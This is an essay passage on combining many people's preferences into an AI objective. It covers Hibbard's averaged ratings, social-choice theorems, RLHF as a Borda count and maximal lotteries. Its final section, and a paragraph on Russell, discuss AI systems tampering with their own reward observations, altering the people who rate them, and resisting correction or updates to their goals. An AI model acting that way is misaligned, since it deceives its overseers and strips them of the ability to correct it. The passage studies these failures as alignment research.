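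But people can use the range differently. Suppose ten friends are choosing a holiday. One rates the beach at 1 and the mountains at 0, while the other nine each rate the beach at 0.45 and the mountains at 0.55. The beach wins with a total of 5.05 against 4.95. That may be right if the one friend cares ten times as much as each of the others, but it's unfair if she just tends to give extreme ratings. People who knew how the system worked would also have a reason to exaggerate, and accurate models of them would reproduce the exaggeration.

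A designer could rescale each person's ratings so that her favourite option gets 1 and her least favourite gets 0. The mountains would then win by nine to one. But this would give a mild preference as much weight as a matter of life and death.

Russell is more optimistic than Jevons. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that machines could estimate the differences. They might compare how people's brains respond to the same lollipop, or ask how many minutes each person would wait at an airport to get one. Time is a useful unit because everyone has roughly the same amount of it.

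There is also a mathematical argument for adding utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered someone who acts for a group. He assumed that this agent and every member satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the agent is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the agent must then maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and Harsanyi needed a separate appeal to impartiality to make them equal. (Arrow's theorem, which limits what can be done with rankings alone, is a separate problem.)

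As Russell points out, Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about how the world will develop. In his example, Alice wants to see a film and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. A robot can please both by promising the film if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get their own way. Hibbard's AI would use its own forecast instead. That should lead to better results if its forecast is better than theirs, but Alice and Bob might not accept a plan based on a forecast they don't believe.

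### Giving more weight to the worst off

A plain average can favour a future in which a few people suffer badly. Hibbard therefore applies a function f to each rating before averaging:

U(z) = (1/|D|) Σ f(u(d, z)).

He requires f to have a positive first derivative and a negative second derivative. This means that raising anyone's rating always helps, but it helps less if the rating is already high. The square root is a simple example:

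| Ratings of two people | Plain average | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The plain average favours the unequal future and the square roots favour the equal one. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation.

Hibbard considered going further and maximizing only the lowest rating, a rule called maximin that is often associated with the philosopher John Rawls. He rejected it partly because even the most progressive societies don't reserve all their help for their least contented member. The rule also fails if one person rates every future at 0, because the minimum is then always 0 and the AI has no basis for choosing between futures. The same happens if someone dies, because Hibbard counts a dead person's rating as 0. Excluding the dead would be worse, since the AI could then raise the minimum by letting the unhappiest person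 die.

How well f protects minorities depends on its shape. Suppose a policy raises 99 people from 0.50 to 0.51 and lowers one person from 0.50 to 0. The policy raises the plain average, because the gains total 0.99 and the loss is only 0.50. With square roots, the gains total 0.697 and the loss is 0.707, so the AI narrowly rejects the policy. It would accept if 101 people gained. A function that curves more sharply near zero would protect the one person against a larger majority, but the ratings themselves don't determine which function to use.

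The function f also conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose an AI can give two people 0.3 each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. The toss gives each person an expected rating of 0.5, so both prefer it if the ratings work like von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. But the average of the square roots is 0.55 if both get 0.3 and only 0.5 whoever wins the toss, so the AI would refuse a gamble that both people want. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum essay, argues that designers should give up terms for equality that conflict with Harsanyi's axioms.

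A supporter of f could reply that one of the two will end up with nothing, and that this matters even if both agreed to the toss. It's also unclear whether the ratings work like von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, because Hibbard's AI asks people for a number rather than which gambles they would accept. If the ratings measure something else, such as contentment, preferring 0.3 each may be reasonable. Hibbard's *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) calls the function "a hack" and adds that there seem to be no good theoretical answers.

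### Judgments that almost everyone shares

Hibbard's main argument for safety doesn't require precise ratings. He claims that every sane person gives human extinction nearly the lowest possible value, so the average will be very low too, and an AI that maximizes the average won't cause extinction. The same would apply to anything else a large majority abhors.

Averaging makes widely shared judgments robust, such as the judgment that human extinction would be bad. Suppose 97% of people rate extinction at 0.02, and the other 3% think it would be best and rate it at 1. The average is about 0.05. If people give the present world an average of 0.5, a bias would have to shift the comparison by more than 0.45 to make extinction look better.

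Muehlhauser and Hibbard debated this argument by email in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, agreed that a very intelligent machine could learn human values, but pointed out that learning them wouldn't make it try to satisfy them. He also thought nobody yet knew what "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction" meant. For example, it isn't clear whether people with heavily enhanced brains would count as human, or whether "values" refers to signals in the brain or to what people would want after reflection.

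Hibbard accepted that no solution would be perfect, because people are inconsistent and their values can be combined in many ways. But he thought there was a range of adequate solutions, which he called the "convex hull" of the inconsistency and ambiguity. A convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a given set of points. He seems to mean that any reasonable compromise will lie somewhere among people's conflicting judgments. If all those judgments rank extinction near the bottom, so will every reasonable compromise. This is persuasive for extinction, but if two patients need the same kidney, reasonable compromises could favour either one.

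The first of Muehlhauser's three objections was that most people think some fates are worse than death, so extinction wouldn't get the lowest possible value. Hibbard replied that people who prefer death usually have a problem they can't solve, and that a powerful AI could offer them other solutions. He also softened his claim from "maximally" to "nearly maximal" negative value. This barely weakens his argument, because extinction only has to score below the alternatives.

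Muehlhauser also noted that some people would welcome extinction if it were painless. The philosopher David Benatar has argued that it is better never to have been born, and some people believe that preventing suffering matters more than anything else. Hibbard answered that such views don't accurately express human values, because natural selection gave people a desire to survive. Muehlhauser asked whether Hibbard was excluding the conclusions people reach through philosophy, and the dialogue ended without an answer. Hibbard didn't need to exclude anyone, because if few people hold these views, everyone else's values already outweigh them in the average. Deciding in advance whose values are genuine also fits poorly with "one person, one vote".

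The third objection was that a powerful machine would take its instructions literally and carry them out in ways nobody expected. Muehlhauser cited *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots must "serve and obey and guard men from harm" and end up taking away people's freedom. Hibbard replied that this was a nine-word rule invented for a story, and that an AI that had learned people's values would know they value liberty. Muehlhauser agreed that the story wasn't about extinction, but said there are many other futures people would hate. In one, an AI fills the solar system with tiny digital minds that replay a single wonderful experience forever.

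Hibbard's rating procedure might not catch a future in which a wonderful experience never ends, because a modelled person explores only a short period of the future. She would be more likely to notice futures that are bad at every moment, such as one where people live in cages.

Hibbard's argument about extinction has another gap, which the dialogue didn't cover. An AI that maximizes expected utility may take a risk of a terrible result in return for a good chance of an excellent one. Suppose people rate extinction at 0.05 on average, the present world at 0.5 and a much better world at 0.9. The AI will gamble on the better world if its chance of success p satisfies

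0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) > 0.5, which means p > 0.53.

It would therefore accept up to a 47% risk of extinction. If everyone gave exactly these ratings, using their square roots would lower the figure to about 33%. If people instead rated the present world at 0.89, an AI using the plain average would accept a risk of only about 1.2%. In both cases everyone agrees that extinction is terrible, but the AI's behaviour depends on how people spread their other ratings along the scale. A designer could fix the scale by asking people which gambles they would accept, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, but the answers would depend on how well people reason about small probabilities.

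Hibbard said the most difficult issue was people's tendency to treat others differently depending on their group. Some people want whole groups to be subjugated or killed, and an average would count those wishes. He suggested using "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the values that go into the utility function, without changing the people who hold them.

Harsanyi similarly proposed ignoring sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Russell agrees that designers should give little weight to a wish to hurt others, but he thinks envy and pride are harder to remove. They are very common and may be important for self-esteem. An AI may also struggle to isolate them, because someone who cares a lot about her neighbour but envies him can behave just like someone who cares about him only a little.

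### How Russell's proposal differs

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* sets out three principles. A machine should have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences as far as possible, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard saw the book as vindicating his own ideas. Both men imagine modelling each person's preferences separately and having people judge detailed previews of possible futures. Both also start by treating everyone equally.

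Russell's and Hibbard's proposals differ most in how they handle uncertainty. Russell's machine is uncertain about what people want. If someone reaches for the off switch, it infers that it is probably doing something she dislikes, and it lets her switch it off. Hibbard's learning agent selects the single most probable model, and the acting agent treats that model as correct until the learning agent selects a new one. Hibbard suggests relearning often, perhaps at every step, so the AI could correct its mistakes, but its formula gives it no incentive to accept correction. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* warns that an agent maximizing its current utility function may try to prevent later updates, and develops a more complicated design to stop this.

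Russell also doubts that machines will soon have a complete model of how people think, either in general or for particular individuals. Hibbard's first agent needs such a model for every person. Russell more modestly suggests studying the main ways in which people depart from rationality and allowing for them when interpreting what people do.

In 2012, Hibbard said he had no proof that his AI would avoid all unintended behaviour, and in 2019 he described it as finitely computable but "not practically computable". Even with only ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there would be 10⁴⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, and billions of modelled people would have to explore and rate each one. He suggests rating a random sample of histories and using simpler models of people. Sampling adds noise, which a larger sample can reduce. But a simplified model is likely to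 make the same mistakes about many people, so it can bias the average.

Even if an AI could compute the average, weighting everyone equally would cause a practical problem. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. Russell suggests that Robbie may need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid for him, or that society could compensate her when he helps others. But if loyalty depends on price, people who can afford better robots will get more weight. In 2012, Hibbard worried most about a similar danger, that an AI would understand human values very well and use them to serve the rich and powerful.

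## Does combining many people's preferences give a stable ranking?

Averaging people's ratings works only if a rating of 0.7 means the same thing from one person as from another. Most of the feedback used to train today's chatbots avoids this problem because people only say which of two answers they prefer. A designer then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or choice.

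The result of combining preferences can be stable in three senses. It may be free of cycles, so that there is a best option. It may change little when someone adds or removes an option, or when a few raters change. And it may resist strategic answers, so that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

### A hundred consistent raters

Suppose 100 people compare three answers, and each of them has a complete and transitive ranking:

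- 40 rank them A, B, C.
- 35 rank them B, C, A.
- 25 rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though no individual voter's do. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785. The vote has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other one head to head.

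Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed counting points instead. In a Borda count, an option gets one point each time a rater ranks it above another option. A gets 65 + 40 = 105 points, B gets 35 + 75 = 110 and C gets 25 + 60 = 85, so B wins. But if C, the least popular option, is removed, A beats B by 65 to 35, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

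In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule based on rankings has some trouble of this kind. Suppose that two or more people rank at least three options in any order they like, and that the rule must always return a complete and transitive group ranking. Then no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
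- No dictator: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Every practical rule either violates at least one of the three conditions or sometimes fails to return a ranking. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but can return a cycle. The Borda count always returns a ranking but violates independence, as it did when C withdrew. The Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins, violates independence too.

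Some methods don't return a full ranking. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* treats cycles of votes as collective ties and removes them. Two opposite votes on the same pair also count as a cycle. Removing the largest set of cycles eliminates 270 of the 100 raters' 300 votes on pairs. The remaining 30 put A and B above C but don't rank A against B.

A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. The margins are 30 for A over B, 50 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so A gets 0.5, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3. A simpler method, random dictatorship, draws one rater at random and follows her ranking.

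| Method | Result for the 100 raters | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A over B, B over C, C over A | Transitivity |
| Borda count | B, then A, then C | Independence |
| Copeland rule | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Removing cycles of votes | A and B above C | Completeness and independence |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A fixed ranking |
| Random dictatorship | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% | A fixed ranking |

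The theorem doesn't apply to averaged ratings, which Hibbard proposes using, because ratings contain more information than rankings. Suppose each of the 100 raters gives her favourite 1, her second choice 0.5 and her last choice 0. The averages are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C. If C drops out and nobody changes her other ratings, B still leads. B leads even though 65 people prefer A, because they prefer it by only half a point each, while the other 35 prefer B by a full point.

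Ratings avoid Arrow's result only if they are comparable between people and keep their meaning when the list of options changes. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if they aren't comparable. The second condition fails if people stretch their ratings to fill the scale. If C is removed, each rater gives 1 to her favourite of the remaining two options and 0 to the other. A then leads B by 0.65 to 0.35 on average, so the ranking of A and B again depends on whether C is an option.

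Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, is the main argument for adding utilities rather than counting votes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify training an AI on such a sum.

Harsanyi's theorem requires every member of the group to satisfy the axioms, so it doesn't apply if someone has cyclic preferences. The problem is worse if everyone violates an axiom in the same way, for example by making both of the majority choices in the Allais pattern. No utility function fits both choices, so an AI must either break the axioms or overrule a unanimous preference. A designer can first change each person's preferences to satisfy the axioms and then add the resulting utilities. But the theorem then applies only to the changed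 preferences, and different ways of changing them produce different sums.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

The method used to train a chatbot contains a voting rule, though few developers choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, as an implicit aggregation rule.

For the usual Bradley-Terry model, that rule is the Borda count. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a short proof. It assumes that developers know exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and that the model can give every answer any score. At the best-fitting scores r, every answer y then satisfies

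Borda(y) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over answers z drawn from the pool.

Here Borda(y) is the chance that a random rater prefers y to z, counting the case z = y as half a win. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

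The fitted scores for the 100 raters are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 52% of people prefer B to A, but only 35% do. Further training can greatly amplify this small lead. In the standard setup, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × score) and rescales the results, where k reflects how hard the developers optimize. If the three answers start out equally likely and k is 50, the chatbot will give answer B about 97% of the time.

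The winner also depends on which answers the raters happen to see. If a fraction c of the answers in the pool are copies of C, B's Borda score exceeds A's by

0.35c − 0.15(1 − c),

which is positive only when c is above 0.3. With one copy of each answer, c is a third and B wins. If someone adds a paraphrase of A, c falls to a quarter and A wins, although the raters' opinions haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a realistic problem for language models, because they produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of the pool. It provably limits the effect of near-copies, but the designer has to decide how to measure the similarity of two answers.

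Borda scores can contradict a majority preference even when there is no cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population in which two-fifths rank three options red, green, blue, and three-fifths rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three to two, but for every five people, red gets seven Borda points and blue gets six. In the simulation, RLHF chose red almost every time, while a method based on maximal lotteries almost always chose blue.

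Red is still a defensible choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two-fifths of people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which critics say can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. The problem is that developers who think they are estimating quality have chosen to favour broad acceptability without discussing it.

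Some developers keep only the majority's choice in each pair before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule. Blue would then win because it beats both other options, but the 100 raters' preferences would produce a three-way tie. The Copeland rule also treats a 51-to-49 majority the same as a 99-to-1 majority.

### How much can a comparison-based method lose?

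Comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions about paying for college. A few low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, US government grants for students like them, while the other students would slightly prefer a shorter answer. Suppose the 20% who need the information rate an answer that includes it at 1 and one that omits it at 0, while the rest rate them 0.5 and 0.6. The answer with the information has the higher average rating, 0.60 against 0.48. But if each student picks the answer they prefer, 80% choose the one without it.

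Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large this kind of loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where the scores are the person's utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β makes choices less random. At β = 5, a person who gives x the highest possible utility and y the lowest picks x more than 99% of the time.

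If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everybody else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority almost always picks the special answer. The majority is nearly indifferent and picks against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits about 50 to 50. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it.

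Maximal lotteries achieve the limit D exactly. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most D², or about 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, the Borda count's distortion is at least about β, which is twice D.

The difference grows when developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, as they usually do. Suppose there are three possible answers to a request. A thorough answer is excellent, but the original model hardly ever produces it. The other two are a short answer and an odd one, which the model produces often. With β = 5, people's utilities might be:

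| | Thorough | Short | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The short answer has an average utility of 0.194 and the odd one 0.03. People pick the short answer over the odd one in 71% of direct comparisons. But the odd answer beats the thorough one in 3.6% of comparisons, while the short answer beats it in only 3.2%. If nearly all the comparisons involve the thorough answer, the reward model scores the odd answer higher than the short one. The chatbot can't produce the thorough answer much more often without straying too far from the original model, so RLHF makes it give the odd one, which has less than a sixth of the short answer's average utility. In a similar example with β = 10, average utility can fall by a factor of more than 600.

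Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the choice of an answer as a game, keeps the distortion at or below D even with this restriction. But these are worst cases, and the RLHF example relies on comparing answers that the original model rarely gives. Nobody has yet established how bad RLHF can be when developers draw the comparison pairs from the original model.

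More informative questions would reduce the loss for any method. With one comparison per person, a designer can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them.

### When everyone agrees and the score doesn't

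The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of an answer, so changing one answer's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that such a model can violate unanimity, ranking answer Y above answer X even though every rater prefers X.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens with an example that needs only one rater. In concrete terms, suppose she cares a lot about accuracy and a little about length, preferring longer answers. Answer a is much longer than answer b and equally accurate. Answer c is slightly shorter than b and slightly more accurate. She prefers a to c and c to b. Two of her three comparisons involve a large difference in length, and none involves a large difference in accuracy. If the program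 has a limited total weight to divide between the two features, it fits her choices best by putting nearly all of it on length. It then ranks b above c, although she prefers c and her choices are consistent.

With several raters, the weights don't need an explicit limit, because disagreement between raters also keeps them from growing too large. Large weights make the model assign very low probability to the choices of raters who disagree with its prediction.

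Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a more flexible function, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with bounded weights. They also prove that a linear model respects unanimity in an idealized setting where the two options in every training pair are the same distance apart and their differences point in every direction equally often. Even in that setting, the model can contradict a majority ranking that contains no cycle.

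The proofs show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen. The failures require all voters to agree, which is rare with many raters. Agreement is more likely in the case Hollender and Kraiczy consider, where the voters are a few written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

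### Choosing by lottery

For a single question with a fixed list of answers, Nash learning produces a maximal lottery. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is exactly tied, it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. Otherwise it mixes at least three answers. It still picks the Condorcet winner when other answers form a cycle. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so Nash learning always picks the fourth.

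Liu and colleagues see the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since a fully optimized RLHF model tends to repeat a single answer. But a minority gets a share only when the majority's preferences happen to form a cycle. A group that makes up 49% of the population gets nothing if the other 51% agree on a favourite.

Maximal lotteries also don't change when an answer they never pick is removed or an exact copy of an answer is added. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, no matter how close it is to the original.

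Changes in the raters can have larger effects. If two of the 35 people who rank B, C, A switch to A, B, C, the Borda winner changes from B to A, by 109 points to 108. The lottery's probabilities barely change, with A still at 50%, B at 16% and C at 34%. If nine people switch, C still beats A, by 51 to 49. If two more switch, A beats C by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so its probability in the lottery jumps from 50% to 100%. Average ratings can't jump like this, because one rater in 100 can move an average by at most 0.01. But an AI that always picks the option with the highest average can still switch abruptly between two options whose averages are nearly equal.

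### How often do majorities cycle?

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. With three answers there are six possible rankings, and if every division of the population among those six is equally likely, the majority's preferences form a cycle about 6% of the time.

More answers make cycles more likely. Suppose at least three raters each rank n answers at random. The probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks more slowly than the probability of having no cycle, roughly as 1/√n for three raters. Liu and colleagues extend both results to a model in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and a rater fills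 each place in her ranking by drawing from the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. The extended results require the weights to stay within fixed limits as n grows.

The cycles in this model come from asking too few people, so we should be cautious about concluding from them that reward models can't represent human preferences. In the whole population, the share who prefer an answer with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). The majority therefore always prefers the answer with the higher weight, and there are no cycles if all the weights differ. For a fixed list of answers, the majority preferences of a large enough panel would almost certainly match that order. The 100 raters, however, produce a cycle because they belong to three groups with opposing views, and polling a million people with the same mix of views would produce the same cycle. We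 would need data to know how often real disagreements follow this pattern.

There is little data on majority cycles. Observing one requires several people to judge the same three answers, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many open datasets each annotator rates a different set. Even with three annotators per question, an observed cycle could be due to chance, because three people ranking three answers at random produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%.

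Most published counts of cycles are not based on people's preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a widely used test for language models, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and a subject counted if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles in a comparison of models on one financial task, and suggests that larger and more varied sets of models are more likely to contain them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) has a dataset full of cycles, but they were created deliberately by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next.

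Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes comes closest to measuring cycles in people's preferences, and the cyclic part of those votes was small. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle from outside AI, which the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in 2001 in a poll on who should be Denmark's prime minister. So majority cycles in human feedback are possible, but there is no good evidence that they are common.

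The choice of aggregation rule may matter more in practice than cycles, because it can change the ranking even when there is no cycle. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three annotators accepted more than one of the responses. Which kind of response ranked first depended on whether the count included only the top response to each prompt or every response with majority support.

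### Strategic answers

So far the raters have answered honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, without using chance, either has a dictator or sometimes lets somebody gain by misreporting her ranking.

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. If six of the 40 people who rank the answers A, B, C, in that order, report A, C, B instead, B falls to 104 points and A wins with 105. This is risky, because if 21 of them do it, C wins with 106 points, and C is the answer they like least.

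Maximal lotteries can reward people for pretending to like an option less than they do. If ten of the same 40 people falsely claim to prefer B to A, A's margin over B shrinks from 30 to 10. The lottery then gives A 62.5%, B 25% and C 12.5%. The lie has raised A's chances and more than halved those of C, the ten people's least favourite. People can manipulate averages of ratings simply by exaggerating.

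Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two methods resist strategic answers in a model where each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. One is a random dictatorship, where a false ranking can only hurt the person who gives it. The other is a separate vote on each question the AI will face, where every question has two options. But if the choices are between A and B, B and C, and C and A, separate votes by the 100 raters produce the same cycle again.

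| Method | Free of cycles? | Steady when options or raters change? | Resists strategic answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | No | Other options have no effect, but close votes can flip | Yes, if the questions are separate |
| Borda count (standard reward model) | Yes | No | No |
| Average of comparable ratings | Yes | Yes, if ratings don't depend on the list of options | No |
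| Maximal lottery (Nash learning) | Yes, by using chance | Partly | No |
| Random dictatorship | Yes, by using chance | Yes | Yes |

Random dictatorship does best on all three tests, but few people would want a powerful AI to use it. If one rater in 100 ranks a catastrophe first, random dictatorship gives the catastrophe a 1% chance, while a maximal lottery gives no chance to an option that loses every head-to-head vote. Random dictatorship also misses compromises. Suppose three friends each love a different restaurant, hate the other two, and like a fourth almost as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship never picks the fourth restaurant, although it beats each of the others by two votes to one.

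Paid annotators who compare chatbot answers may have little reason to lie, because they rarely have a stake in the result. People would have far more reason to lie if their answers determined how a powerful AI treated them. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention a training method that limits what a dishonest rater can gain by taking the median of separately fitted models, but its protection is only approximate. An and Du list strategic manipulation among the field's open problems, and warn that a learned rule can look safe in testing only because the test missed the most advantageous lie.

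## Does an objective built from many people's values prevent wireheading?

Averaging over many people's values does not by itself prevent wireheading. An AI can delude itself by altering its own observations, however many people are included. Including more people can make it harder for the AI to corrupt the reward generator, which here means altering the people whose judgments define its utility, but only if it has to alter them one at a time. Hibbard's design protects against wireheading by calculating utility from a model of the world and by using the judgments of people as they are now.

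### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between an AI and the world. At each step, the AI acts on the world and gives the box a program that can replace any observation with another. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. It stands for any means an AI might find to control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

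A reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward that arrives as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the highest reward, 1, for ever. The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is then worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a full reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

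P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which means P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that can earn 0.7 honestly will use the box by the time it is 77% sure that the box exists.

The same argument applies if the reward is the average of a million people's ratings. The average still reaches the agent as a single number, and the box can replace that number with 1 without changing anyone's rating.

Ring and Orseau considered three other agents. A goal-seeking agent tries to observe, as soon as possible, that it has reached its goal, so it will fake those observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that scores points for predicting its observations will use the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it looks for observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and faked ones would teach it little. That aim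 is too specialized to help a designer who wants an AI to serve people.

An AI that deludes itself may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the world can change. They argued that, in a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to survive. The faked reward lasts only as long as the agent's program does, so the agent has a reason to stop anyone from altering it. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not rigorous proofs.

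### Calculating utility from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, based his solution on the way people avoid deluding themselves. For example, when his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from his mental model of them that they are reasonably happy. Because he wants the real dogs to be well, he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

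An AI with a model-based utility function works in a similar way. It uses its past actions and observations to find the most probable model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model. If h is the history of its actions and observations, and z is a possible history of the world's hidden states,

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z).

The AI can't observe z directly, so it weights the utility of each z by its probability.

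Hibbard's first example is a tiny world with three on-off variables. They follow a repeating pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The AI observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but this doesn't change the third variable, so it can't raise the score directly, and it destroys information the AI needs to guess. While the AI watches, it can always guess correctly, because the third variable copies the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier. After 100 steps without looking, it would be right only about 66% of the time, because it would have missed the accumulated errors. Hibbard proves that this AI does not overwrite its observations.

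The example assumes that the world is partly unpredictable. If the variables followed their pattern perfectly, an AI that had learned the pattern would no longer need to observe anything, so it would have no reason to protect its sensors. The assumption is mild, since the real world is often unpredictable.

A more demanding condition is that designers must specify the AI's objective before the AI has learned its model. In the example, "the variable that is not observed" picks out exactly one thing, but a specification like "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing, or the wrong thing, in the model the AI later learns. The model also has to be accurate. In Hibbard's book, an AI that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. Hibbard argues from examples and has no proof that covers a broad class of agents.

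*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adds a further condition that the utility function must depend on the rest of the world rather than on the reward sensor's reading. A model of the world includes the AI's own sensors, so a designer could define utility as the number the reward sensor shows. That would technically be a function of the modelled world, but the AI could still maximize it by tampering with the sensor.

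People's ratings are part of the world outside the AI. An AI whose objective depends on the ratings people really give gains nothing by faking them on its own sensors, but it may gain by changing the people who give them.

### Altering the people who judge

In 2001, Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness. An average of ratings has the same weakness if the AI asks future people to rate their own lives, because the AI's actions affect what those people will be like.

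Suppose an AI can either help people honestly or alter them, through drugs, surgery or persuasion, so that they are content with anything. With invented numbers, their average ratings might be:

| What the AI does | Rating by future people | Rating by present people |
|---|---|---|
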